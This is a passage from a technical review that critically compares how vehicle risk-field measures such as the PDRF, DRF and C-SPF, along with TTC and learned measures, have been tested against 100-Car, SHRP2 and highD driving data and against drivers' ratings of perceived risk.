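Finally, a test should measure false alarms with dangerous events about as rare as they are on the road. The 100-Car recordings contain 60 crashes and 768 near-crashes from about 2 million miles of driving, or one event every 2,400 miles (3,900 km). At an average of 50 km/h, that is one every 78 hours. If a system caught every event and gave one false alarm an hour, about one in 79 of its alarms would be correct. In the simulations and the 100-Car comparisons below, between 7% and 66% of the cases are dangerous, so the same system would look far more reliable there than on the road.

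### Three recorded near-crashes

Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues first tested the PDRF on three near-crashes from the 100-Car study. The recordings lack the sideways motion of surrounding vehicles, so they chose one event that involved only the ego car and two in which the other car stayed in its lane. These cases can't test how well the PDRF measures risk from another vehicle at the side.

In the first event, the ego car drifted towards a concrete barrier and the driver steered back. The PDRF began to rise at 2 s, peaked at 3.2 s and was almost zero again by 3.6 s. The comparison measure was time to lane crossing, which is the distance to the lane edge divided by the sideways speed towards it. It became infinite at 3.8 s, when the car stopped moving towards the barrier. The PDRF was already negligible by then because its energy term also depends on the speed towards the barrier. The paper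 nevertheless treats the infinite value as a weakness of time to lane crossing, because the barrier was still close.

The other two events were rear-end near-crashes. In the first, the driver realised late how hard the car ahead was braking, and had to brake and swerve. In the second, a driver who was following closely braked as the car ahead slowed to a stop. With a prediction time of 3 s, the PDRF peaked at about the time of the swerve in the first event and about 0.6 s after braking began in the second. TTC fell at about the same times.

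This agreement is weak evidence that the field would work as a warning measure. The driver's reaction ends the danger, so almost any measure based on the gap and the closing speed will peak around then. The usefulness of a warning depends on how much earlier the field crosses a threshold, and these cases had no threshold.

The PDRF's results depended heavily on the prediction time. It detected neither rear-end event with a prediction time of 1 s, and it peaked several times during a single encounter when the time was 4 s. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues used 3 s in their later simulations.

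### Simulated cut-ins and hard braking

In the simulated cut-ins, the other car starts 15 m ahead in the next lane and, after 6 s, begins to move across at 1 m/s. Each car's speed ranges from 5 to 30 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, which gives 676 combinations. In the hard-braking runs, the lead car starts 20 to 80 m ahead and brakes to a stop at 5 m/s². A TTC below 3 s or a PDRF above 0 J counts as an alarm.

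| Scenario | Runs | Crashes | Found by PDRF | Found by TTC | False alarms, PDRF | False alarms, TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 676 | 49 | 49 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard braking, 80 m | 676 | 416 | 416 | 416 | 51 | 57 |
| Hard braking, 60 m | 361 | 241 | 241 | 241 | 25 | 29 |
| Hard braking, 40 m | 144 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 8 | 11 |
| Hard braking, 20 m | 36 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 1 | 1 |

The PDRF had 85 false alarms in the 1,217 hard-braking runs, and TTC had 98. The published PDRF counts for the 80 m row add up to 673 runs, three short of the total. Even if all three missing runs were false alarms, the PDRF would have 88, still fewer than TTC.

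The field's advantage in the cut-ins is less clear than it looks, because the 24 crashes that TTC missed were all sideswipes and were probably the same situation repeated 24 times. If both cars hold their speeds, the outcome depends only on the difference between those speeds. The table below assumes lanes 3.75 m wide, cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and a starting distance of 15 m between centres. With these values, the other car's side reaches the ego car's path 7.95 s into the run.

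| Ego car's extra speed | Other car's centre at 7.95 s | Result | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | At least 15 m ahead | No crash | 351 |
| 1 m/s | 7 m ahead | Rear-end crash later | 25 |
| 2 m/s | 1 m behind | Sideswipe | 24 |
| 3 m/s or more | At least 8.8 m behind | Ego car already past | 276 |

This gives 25 rear-end crashes and 24 sideswipes, exactly the numbers of crashes that TTC detected and missed. Two-dimensional TTC would have detected the sideswipes too. When the other car starts to move across, its side is 1.95 m from the ego car's and closing at 1 m/s, which gives a two-dimensional TTC of 1.95 s. In this calculation, two-dimensional TTC detects all 49 crashes with no false alarms, the same result as the PDRF.

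The PDRF also benefited from an acceleration spread chosen for each scenario. The sideways spread, for example, was 0.1 m/s² for the cut-ins and 0.2 m/s² for the hard braking. This choice can greatly change the calculated risk, even in ordinary overtaking. Suppose the ego car is 3 m/s faster than a car in the next lane and will draw level with it in 3 s. Raising the sideways spread from 0.1 m/s² to the typical 0.2 m/s² increases the collision probability from about 7 in a million to 1.5%, and the risk from about 0.01 J to 25 J.

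Both values are above 0 J, yet the cut-in runs produced no false alarms, so the program presumably rounded very small risks down to zero. With the wider spread, it would probably have flagged many harmless overtakings. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues acknowledge that too large a spread can cause false warnings in cut-ins and that too small a spread can lead to missed crashes in hard braking. A car can't pick the right setting in advance because it can't predict which situation will come next.

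In the hard-braking runs, TTC was certain to detect every crash because it reaches zero at impact. Lowering its threshold from 3 s to 2 s would still have caught all 801 crashes, probably with fewer false alarms but later warnings. The comparison leaves out warning times, so the small difference in false alarms means little. According to the paper, many of the false alarms were near misses, so a driver might have welcomed them.

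The last simulated example compares four paths for a car whose lane is about to end. Staying in the lane is the safest path under both the multi-step PDRF and a version of TTC averaged over many predicted trajectories. The worst path under the PDRF is a lane change with braking at 2 m/s², because a crash there would be severe, whereas the worst under the averaged TTC is a lane change with gentler braking. There is no recorded outcome to show which is right. The paper calls for a test on a large set of recordings that includes crashes, near-crashes and ordinary driving.

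### Six measures on 85 recorded events

In 2021, Lu and colleagues compared the PDRF with five established measures on 85 rear-end events from the 100-Car study, 84 near-crashes and one crash. They kept only events in which the driver braked without steering and the braking had a clear starting point.

A clustering program divided the events into 28 of high risk and 57 of medium or low risk, based on how hard and how abruptly the driver braked. None of the six measures determines these labels, so the test meets the first condition. However, a driver who spots a serious danger early can brake gently, and the event will then be labeled less risky than it was.

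The thresholds also followed the same rule for every measure, which was to catch all 28 high-risk events and flag as few others as possible. In the table, precision is the share of flagged events that were high-risk. Alarm time runs from the first alarm to the end of the event. F1 combines missed high-risk events and false alarms into one score, and the table shows its average change when the measured closing speed contained errors.

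| Measure | Calibrated setting | Other events flagged (of 57) | Precision | Alarm time | Change in F1 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Below 4.5 s | 50 | 0.36 | 5.2 s | 0.019 | 0.2 ms |
| PDRF | Probability above 0.3 | 50 | 0.36 | 6.7 s | 0.004 | 3,226 ms |
| DRAC | Above 0.35 m/s² | 52 | 0.35 | 8.8 s | 0.016 | 0.6 ms |
| CFS | Above 0.01 | 53 | 0.35 | 10.9 s | 0.009 | 83 ms |
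| PFS | Above 0.9 | 54 | 0.34 | 14.6 s | 0.006 | 297 ms |
| PICUD | Below 0 m, braking at 3.4 m/s² | 55 | 0.34 | 14.0 s | 0.008 | 25 ms |

Flagging all 85 events would have given a precision of 0.33, so none of the six measures separated the two groups well. TTC and the PDRF did best, each correctly leaving 7 of the 57 less risky events unflagged, and PICUD did worst, with 2.

One reason is that a single difficult event could set a threshold. In one such event, two cars were travelling fast but at similar speeds, so TTC and DRAC indicated little risk. Detecting it required lowering the DRAC threshold to 0.35 m/s². Lu and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from the DRAC formula, so this corresponds to actual braking of less than 0.2 m/s², which a driver would hardly notice. Allowing each measure to miss one or two events would have shown how well it performed on the rest.

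The other reason is that the 57 "other" events were dangerous too. The test checks whether a measure can distinguish a severe near-crash from a milder one, but a warning system should probably react to both. The test includes no ordinary driving, so it can't show how often any of the measures would warn a driver unnecessarily.

The PDRF in this comparison also differs from the one in the simulations, because Lu and colleagues used the collision probability without the crash energy. This removes the severity information, but also the fault that gives two cars at equal speeds a risk of zero. They fitted and tested all the measures on the same 85 events, fitting only a threshold for TTC but a threshold and three internal parameters for the PDRF. The extra parameters should have made the PDRF do slightly better than TTC even if the two were equally good.

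Two measures with equal totals can raise alarms in different situations. With the calibrated settings, TTC would flag the ego car in the motorway scene, because 4 s is below the threshold of 4.5 s. The PDRF would not flag it, because the lead car would have to brake at 11 m/s² for the cars to overlap within the calibrated prediction time of 1.5 s.

#### Early alarms, speed errors and computing time

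PFS and PICUD seem to give the earliest warnings, but they also flagged almost everything, and a measure that sounded an alarm all the time would have the longest alarm time. For a near-crash, the alarm time is also measured to the end of the recording rather than to the event, and the database includes 10 s after each event. If Lu and colleagues used the full recordings, TTC's average of 5.2 s would mean that many of its first alarms came after the danger had passed. They suggest using the times only to compare the measures.

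The result for speed errors is more useful. Lu and colleagues generated 2,310 sets of speed errors, each with an average between −1 and 1 m/s and a spread of up to 1 m/s, and scored every event again. The PDRF's F1 changed one fifth as much as TTC's. The comparison is fair because the two had the same F1 without errors. TTC is sensitive to speed errors because it divides by the closing speed. For an 18 m gap closing at 4 m/s, TTC is 4.5 s, but an error of 1 m/s changes it to 3.6 or 6 s, depending on the direction of the error. In the PDRF, the same error moves the predicted position by 1.5 m, and the assumed spread of accelerations already allows for some uncertainty. The test did not include position errors.

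The PDRF took 3.2 s to compute, about 14,000 times as long as TTC. Lu and colleagues conclude that a computing time of a second is unacceptable for live use, but they define computing time as the total for every time step in all 85 events. If each recording has 400 steps, the PDRF took about 0.1 ms per step, which is fast enough for a car that updates its measurements ten times a second. This time covers only the lengthwise calculation for one other car, so a full two-dimensional PDRF in dense traffic would take longer.

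### Comparing a field with crash counts

Another kind of test checks whether places where a measure finds more conflicts also have more crashes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes regression as the usual method for this, but warns that the ratio of crashes to conflicts may not be stable. If one junction has one crash per 10,000 conflicts and another has one per 40,000, ranking them by conflicts can put them in the wrong order for crashes, even if the measure detects each conflict accurately.

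*A physics-informed road user safety field theory for traffic safety assessments* used extreme value theory, which doesn't rely on a fixed ratio, and found that a safety field outperformed the usual conflict indicators. The researchers extracted road users' paths from 196 hours of video at three junctions with traffic lights in Brisbane. Each road user has a field that represents the safety buffer people usually keep around them, and overlapping fields produce a "risk force". The researchers then estimated the frequency and severity of crashes by extrapolating from the highest forces.

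This is the most direct evidence here that a field's values are related to real crashes, and it includes severity, which TTC can't provide. But three junctions are a small sample, and crash counts vary by chance. A junction that averages nine crashes over the period studied could easily have five or thirteen. The video is also short, averaging about 65 hours per junction, less than 1% of a year, so the predictions depend heavily on the extrapolation. Predicting yearly crashes well also doesn't show that the field would warn an individual driver in time.

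The same statistical method also works with TTC. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes how Anis and colleagues extended their two-dimensional TTC model in 2026 to cover whole road corridors and near misses with roadside objects. Testing a field and two-dimensional TTC with the same statistical model at the same junctions would show whether the field adds anything beyond TTC.

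*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that extreme value theory extrapolates only from conflicts that occurred, so it leaves out states that could have become dangerous but did not count as conflicts. If conflicts are identified by TTC, for example, two cars 5 m apart at equal speeds are never counted. A field that is high for close following would include them, which is an advantage if such situations often lead to crashes but will distort the extrapolation if they rarely do.

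### Learned measures on recorded crashes

SHRP2, a much larger American study of everyday driving, allows measures to be tested on more crashes. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned measure with two-dimensional TTC and three other measures on 2,591 SHRP2 events, including 110 crashes. A version of this work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2026).

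The learned measure, GSSM, needs no crash data for training. Its neural network learns how much space vehicles normally keep in a given situation, and the score is high when the actual gap is unusually small. Part of the ground truth in the 2025 test comes from a vote among the measures, so a measure whose result differs from the others can receive a lower score even when it is right.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, trained a different network on pairs of moments, labelled only to show which was more dangerous. The labels follow three rules:

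- In the run-up to a crash or near-crash, a later moment is riskier than an earlier one.
- Any moment from such an event is riskier than any moment from safe driving.
- A moment becomes riskier if one detail changes for the worse, such as a smaller gap or a higher closing speed.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, then tested it on separate parts of the same data and on SHRP2 crashes. The score in the table is the share of safe sequences that raise no alarm, averaged over thresholds that catch 90% to 100% of the dangerous ones. Guessing would score 5%. The warning time is the longest average warning a measure gave with at least 90% of its alarms correct. Time Advantage is a predicted form of PET, and the Emergency Index measures how hard a driver would have to brake or swerve.

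| Measure | Score, 100-Car | Warning time, 100-Car | Score, SHRP2 crashes | Warning time, SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80% | 3.3 s | 52% | 1.8 s |
| Time Advantage | 84% | 2.9 s | 44% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency Index | 84% | 3.5 s | 45% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 83% | 3.5 s | 77% | 2.6 s |
| Network trained on pairs | 97% | 4.3 s | 86% | 6.0 s |

On the 100-Car data, two-dimensional TTC had a precision of 99% with its threshold set to find 80% of the dangerous sequences, almost the same as the new network's. With the threshold set to find 90%, its precision fell to 65%, compared with the 58% that flagging every sequence would have given. On the SHRP2 crashes, the paper lists its precision as zero at both levels. This presumably means that no threshold caught 80% of the crashes, because any that did would have a precision above zero.

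The network's warning time of 6 s may overstate how early it can detect that a particular crash is about to happen. Its second training rule teaches it to rate every moment of a dangerous event as riskier than all safe driving, including moments before the danger has developed. It may therefore partly recognise the kind of traffic in which crashes happen, which could still be useful.

Neither study includes a risk field in its comparison. On the SHRP2 crashes, GSSM beat all three motion-based formulas, which indirectly supports fields such as the C-SPF that also treat unusually small gaps as risky. However, GSSM accounts for both vehicles' speeds and the direction of approach, while the C-SPF's closeness score uses only the gaps and the ego car's speed, so a closeness field may not do as well.

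Combining measures helped more than replacing one with another. Li and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of GSSM and the Emergency Index that scored 96% on the 100-Car data, while neither measure scored above 84% alone. The two evidently miss different events. If a potential field detected crashes that the other measures missed, it could be worth adding to such a combination even if it were no better than TTC alone.

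The same study is a reason to be careful with simulation results. When Li and colleagues trained their network only on simulated traffic, it scored about 20% on real events. The PDRF simulations used even simpler traffic, in which one car followed a fixed script.

These tests are weakest at measuring false alarms. A measure that raised no false alarms in the 129 safe sequences could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. If each sequence lasts 5 s, that would be up to 17 false alarms an hour. The safe sequences also exclude braking harder than 1.5 m/s². Such braking is common in ordinary driving, for example at traffic lights and in queues, and is when a warning system is most likely to raise a false alarm.

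## Tests against what drivers do and feel

Crashes are too rare for most tests, so researchers check whether a field's value is high when drivers brake, steer, take over from an automated system or say they feel unsafe. This is a direct test for a system meant to keep passengers comfortable, but only an indirect one for a system meant to prevent crashes, because drivers can misjudge danger.

Drivers have little chance to learn how likely a crash is. At one crash per 1.3 million km, someone who drives 15,000 km a year would crash about once every 87 years. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* cites McKenna's argument that drivers cannot keep track of the probability of such rare events, as well as research identifying misjudged risk as an important cause of crashes. A measure that matched drivers' feelings perfectly would be low just before a crash the driver did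 not see coming, which is when a warning is most useful.

### Eight test drivers on a track

Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues tested the Driver's Risk Field (DRF) in a real car so that the risk would feel real (*A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, 2021). Eight male Nissan test drivers, with an average age of 44, drove five laps of a test track manually. On another day, the car drove them for twelve laps. The track had nine curved sectors, one sector with a van parked just outside the lane, two right-angle junctions and no moving traffic.

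The researchers refitted the field to the laps of one test driver and used the same constants for all eight participants. The new fit is 0.75 m wide at the car instead of 0.5 m. In the motorway scene, this would raise the field's height at the third car's near side from about 0.001% of its height at the centre line to 0.6%. (The paper says that the width is a quarter of the car's width, but that would make the Nissan Leaf 3 m wide.)

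For the manual laps, the test compared the drivers' actions with the reduction in risk that the model attributed to them:

1. Calculate the risk at each point as if the driver had kept the wheel straight and driven at the top speed of that lap.
2. Recalculate it with the actual steering angle. The drop in risk is the model's value for steering.
3. Recalculate it with the wheel straight and the actual speed. The drop is the model's value for slowing down.

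The average correlation was 0.69 between the value for steering and the size of the steering angle, and 0.64 between the value for slowing and the reduction in speed. The lowest correlations for any driver were 0.62 and 0.52, respectively. Drivers slowed down earlier than the model predicted, which Kolekar and colleagues attribute to the model's look-ahead time of 3 s.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because the calculation uses the driver's steering and speed. The steering value is zero whenever the wheel is straight, and the slowing value is zero whenever the car is at its top speed. The field also grows with speed, so slowing down lowers the risk wherever a hazard is within range. Even a driver who slowed down at random would therefore produce a positive correlation. A stricter test would predict each action from the state of the car and road a moment earlier.

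In the automated laps, drivers had to keep their hands free to take over, so they spoke their thoughts aloud instead of using a rating device. A sector counted as risky if the driver described it as risky or took over there. The researchers took the highest field value in each sector, grouped similar values, and calculated the share of risky sectors in each group. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the averages for the eight drivers.

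| Part of the track | Sectors driven | Highest field values | r² of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 855 | About 3,500 | 0.98 |
| Parked van | 95 | Up to 2,250 | 0.59 |
| Junctions | 190 | Up to 1,000 | Inconclusive |

The r² of 0.98 measures how well a curve with four adjustable constants fits 14 averages, not how well the field predicts a single comment or takeover. For example, if half the sectors at a given field value were risky, the field value couldn't be used to tell which ones, even if the average lay exactly on the curve. For the parked van, the fit used only eight averages.

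In the curves, distance to the kerb, perhaps combined with speed, might have predicted the comments as well as the field values did, but the paper does not test this. Two sectors had high field values because the automated car drove close to the kerb, and the sharpest bend had a low value because the car slowed down for it. The most common group of words in the risky comments, with 105 mentions, included "close" and "near". The paper points out that time to lane crossing does not account for objects outside the lane, such as the van.

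At the junctions, five of the eight drivers commented on risk or took over when field values were low. The paper calls this result inconclusive because no high values occurred there. That is a fair conclusion about high values, but at low values the field failed to register risk that drivers perceived. Drivers expect that another car may appear at a junction, and the field does not account for this.

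Professional test drivers may also react differently from ordinary passengers, and women may react differently from men. Because the test matched comments to whole sectors, the highest field value may have occurred at a different moment from the one the driver disliked. The test therefore can't show whether the field rises early enough to prevent discomfort. It also had no moving traffic, so it can't show whether the field works better than TTC when the vehicle follows another car or when another car cuts in.

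### Seven situations from published studies

In their 2020 paper, Kolekar and colleagues compared the DRF's simulated driver with published findings about real drivers in seven situations:

- curves of different radii
- lanes of different widths
- a parked car partly blocking the lane
- cars parked beside the road
- following a slower car
- overtaking
- oncoming traffic

The simulated driver usually changed its speed and position in the same direction as people do. For example, it cut corners more in tight curves and wandered more in wide lanes. One set of field constants covered all seven situations. TTC could not cover them all, because it is undefined in an empty bend and does not depend on lane width.

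The paper compared the simulated driver with published trends, not with the paths that drivers took. The simulated driver kept almost the same time headway behind cars travelling at 12.5 and 15 m/s, which agrees with the published trend, but its headway was longer than the average driver's. Any model that slows down near hazards and steers away from them would reproduce many of these trends, and the paper did not run a rival model. The published findings also disagree in places. The simulated driver slowed for oncoming traffic, which matches one study that found drivers slowed significantly but not another that found no significant change.

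### Braking and sideways movement on motorways

Zuo and colleagues used the highD motorway recordings to check whether drivers respond when a score of the Composite Safety Potential Field (C-SPF) is high. They looked at what each driver did in the second after a score passed a threshold:

- After a high collision score for the car ahead, drivers tended to brake, and they braked harder after higher scores.
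- After a high collision score for a car in the next lane, drivers tended to accelerate sideways, away from it.
- After a high closeness score for a car in the next lane, drivers tended to move sideways, away from it.

The braking result does not show an advantage over TTC. For a car straight ahead, the collision score depends only on the time until the cars would meet, so a higher score just means a shorter TTC. The analysis also starts from moments with a high score, so it leaves out drivers who braked hard when the score was low. Counting those cases would show how many dangers the score misses.

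The sideways result may have another explanation. Two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes are about 1.95 m apart, and the closeness score passes its threshold only when they are less than 1.43 m apart, so at least one must be off-centre. A driver who has drifted towards the next lane will usually steer back, whether or not there is a car in it. A fairer test would compare these drivers with others who were equally far off-centre but had no car beside them.

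Zuo and colleagues left out cars that were changing lanes, so their analysis doesn't cover drivers who avoided a risk by moving to another lane. They also used the whole of highD both to fit the closeness field and to analyse it. New recordings, ideally from roads with a different lane width, would show whether drivers still move away at the same threshold.

### Three cases from the same recordings

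Zuo and colleagues then compared the two C-SPF scores with two-dimensional inverse TTC and the older driving safety index in three short episodes. Inverse TTC is 1 divided by TTC, so it rises with danger and is zero when no collision is predicted.

| Episode | Closeness score | Collision score | Inverse TTC | Driving safety index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes twice in stop-and-go traffic | Rises once the gap is small | Rises at both approaches | Similar to the collision score | Rises, but fluctuates more |
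| Driver starts a lane change, then gives up | Rises slightly, later | Rises as the car leaves its lane | Rises at the same time | Rises about 6 s later, as the cars pass |
| Driver moves over while passing a car that has drifted towards the line | Rises before the driver moves | No risk | No risk | Rises about 3 s later, as the cars pass |

The collision score mostly followed inverse TTC. In the abandoned lane change, both identified the car ahead in the target lane, so this episode shows an advantage for the collision score over the safety index but not over TTC. Yet the paper's abstract lists abandoned lane changes among the behaviours that existing models fail to explain.

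Only the third episode shows something that TTC missed. The two cars were not on course to collide, but the gap was small enough that the driver moved away. This supports measuring closeness separately, although the sideways gap alone would have shown the same thing. A field is more useful than the sideways gap alone if it can combine that gap with other dangers on a scale that works across many scenes.

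The comparison with the safety index was uneven because Zuo and colleagues fitted the closeness field to highD but kept the index's original constants. The index's road tests were run well below normal motorway speeds and used k₁ = 1, a value its energy formulas do not allow. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to know which value Zuo and colleagues used instead.

Three episodes can illustrate what a measure responds to, but not how often it is right. To find that out, a researcher could count how many of all the sideways adjustments in the recordings followed a high score, and would also need to count how often the score was high and the driver did nothing.

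### Ratings of perceived risk

Ratings avoid some of the problems with actions, because a person can report feeling unsafe without braking or steering. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* compares four models with ratings from two experiments:

- PCAD, the paper's own model, calculates the smallest change in the ego car's velocity that would take it off a collision course. It then allows for uncertain motion and gives more weight to higher speeds.
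- A regression model uses the gap to the car ahead and how hard that car is braking.
- An adapted version of the Probabilistic Driving Risk Field (PDRF) assumes that both cars keep their present acceleration, apart from random variation in the other car's. It checks four prediction times between 0.5 and 3 s and uses the highest collision probability.
- The DRF uses the ego car's speed and the positions of obstacles, but not their speeds.

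In the motorway scene, the ego car could avoid the lead car by slowing down by 5 m/s or moving sideways at about 0.45 m/s. Without the allowance for uncertainty, PCAD would use the smaller change, giving the lead car a difficulty of 0.45 m/s and the third car zero. The allowance adds an imagined movement of the ego car and the other car towards each other, so a car alongside can also contribute to perceived risk.

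The merging experiment provided 414 ratings of events in which a car merged in front of an automated car and braked. The obstacle experiment provided 2,496 ratings of stationary obstacles that suddenly appeared ahead of a manually driven car. The table shows the typical error in predicting a rating on a scale from 0 to 10. "Other data" means the researchers fitted the model's constants to data from the other experiment.

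| Model | Merging, own data | Merging, other data | Obstacles, own data | Obstacles, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 2.25 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Regression | 2.18 | 7.72 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Adapted PDRF | 2.76 | 4.86 | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| DRF | 2.58 | 5.14 | 2.17 | 3.19 |

The regression model was slightly better than the others for merging, and the DRF was slightly better for obstacles, but each had been developed from the experiment in which it did best. PCAD was a close second in both experiments and was clearly the best when its constants came from the other experiment. An error of more than 2 points is still large, since guessing 5 every time would give an error of about 2.9 if ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 10.

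The DRF's constants changed greatly between the experiments. Its fitted look-ahead time was 1.2 s for merging, which ended the field about 33 m ahead, and 8.1 s for obstacles, which ended it about 203 m ahead. It did best when the researchers held the speed in its formula constant, which removed one of its main features. The adapted PDRF used only its formula for fixed objects in the obstacle experiment, so its poor result there is not evidence about its predictions of moving cars.

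In 2025, He and colleagues repeated part of the comparison using their video ratings of 105 motorway events. They fitted PCAD and the DRF and trained their neural network on some of the events, then tested all three on the rest. The average error was 0.51 for the network, 1.62 for PCAD and 2.12 for the DRF. These errors cannot be compared with those in the table, because the target was a risk curve reconstructed from the ratings of 200 to 300 people per event, not one person's rating.

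The reconstruction probably favoured the network, whose inputs included averages over 5 s. These averages could help the network reproduce the slow fall in risk that the reconstruction assumed, whereas the DRF responds only to the present moment. In nine simulator events that He and colleagues had kept out of the fitting, the reconstructed and recorded curves had an average correlation of 0.72, which gives the reconstruction some support.

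The 2023 and 2025 papers both describe a simulator study with 18 merging events, so they may have used the same one. The 2023 paper did not use its continuous ratings to test the models over time, because participants had pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern whatever the risk at that moment. If both papers used the same recordings, these are weak evidence for how perceived risk changes during an event.

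PCAD ranked above the DRF for moving traffic in both papers, probably because it uses the other car's speed and acceleration, which people evidently care about. In the network, a higher DRAC tended to raise the predicted risk.

People also care about closeness. In one of the 2025 clips, the automated car followed another car closely throughout, and the reconstructed risk stayed at 5.4 out of 10. In another, the lead car braked, and the risk peaked at 5.1 but averaged 2.8. If the two cars in the first clip were travelling at equal speeds, TTC would have been infinite, even though people found that clip one of the more worrying overall.

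Neither paper ranks TTC, although the 2023 paper cites experiments that link perceived risk in car following to inverse TTC and headway. Adding two-dimensional inverse TTC and headway to the test on the 105 events, and scoring them separately and together, would show whether a field predicts people's ratings better than two simple measures that cover closing speed and closeness.
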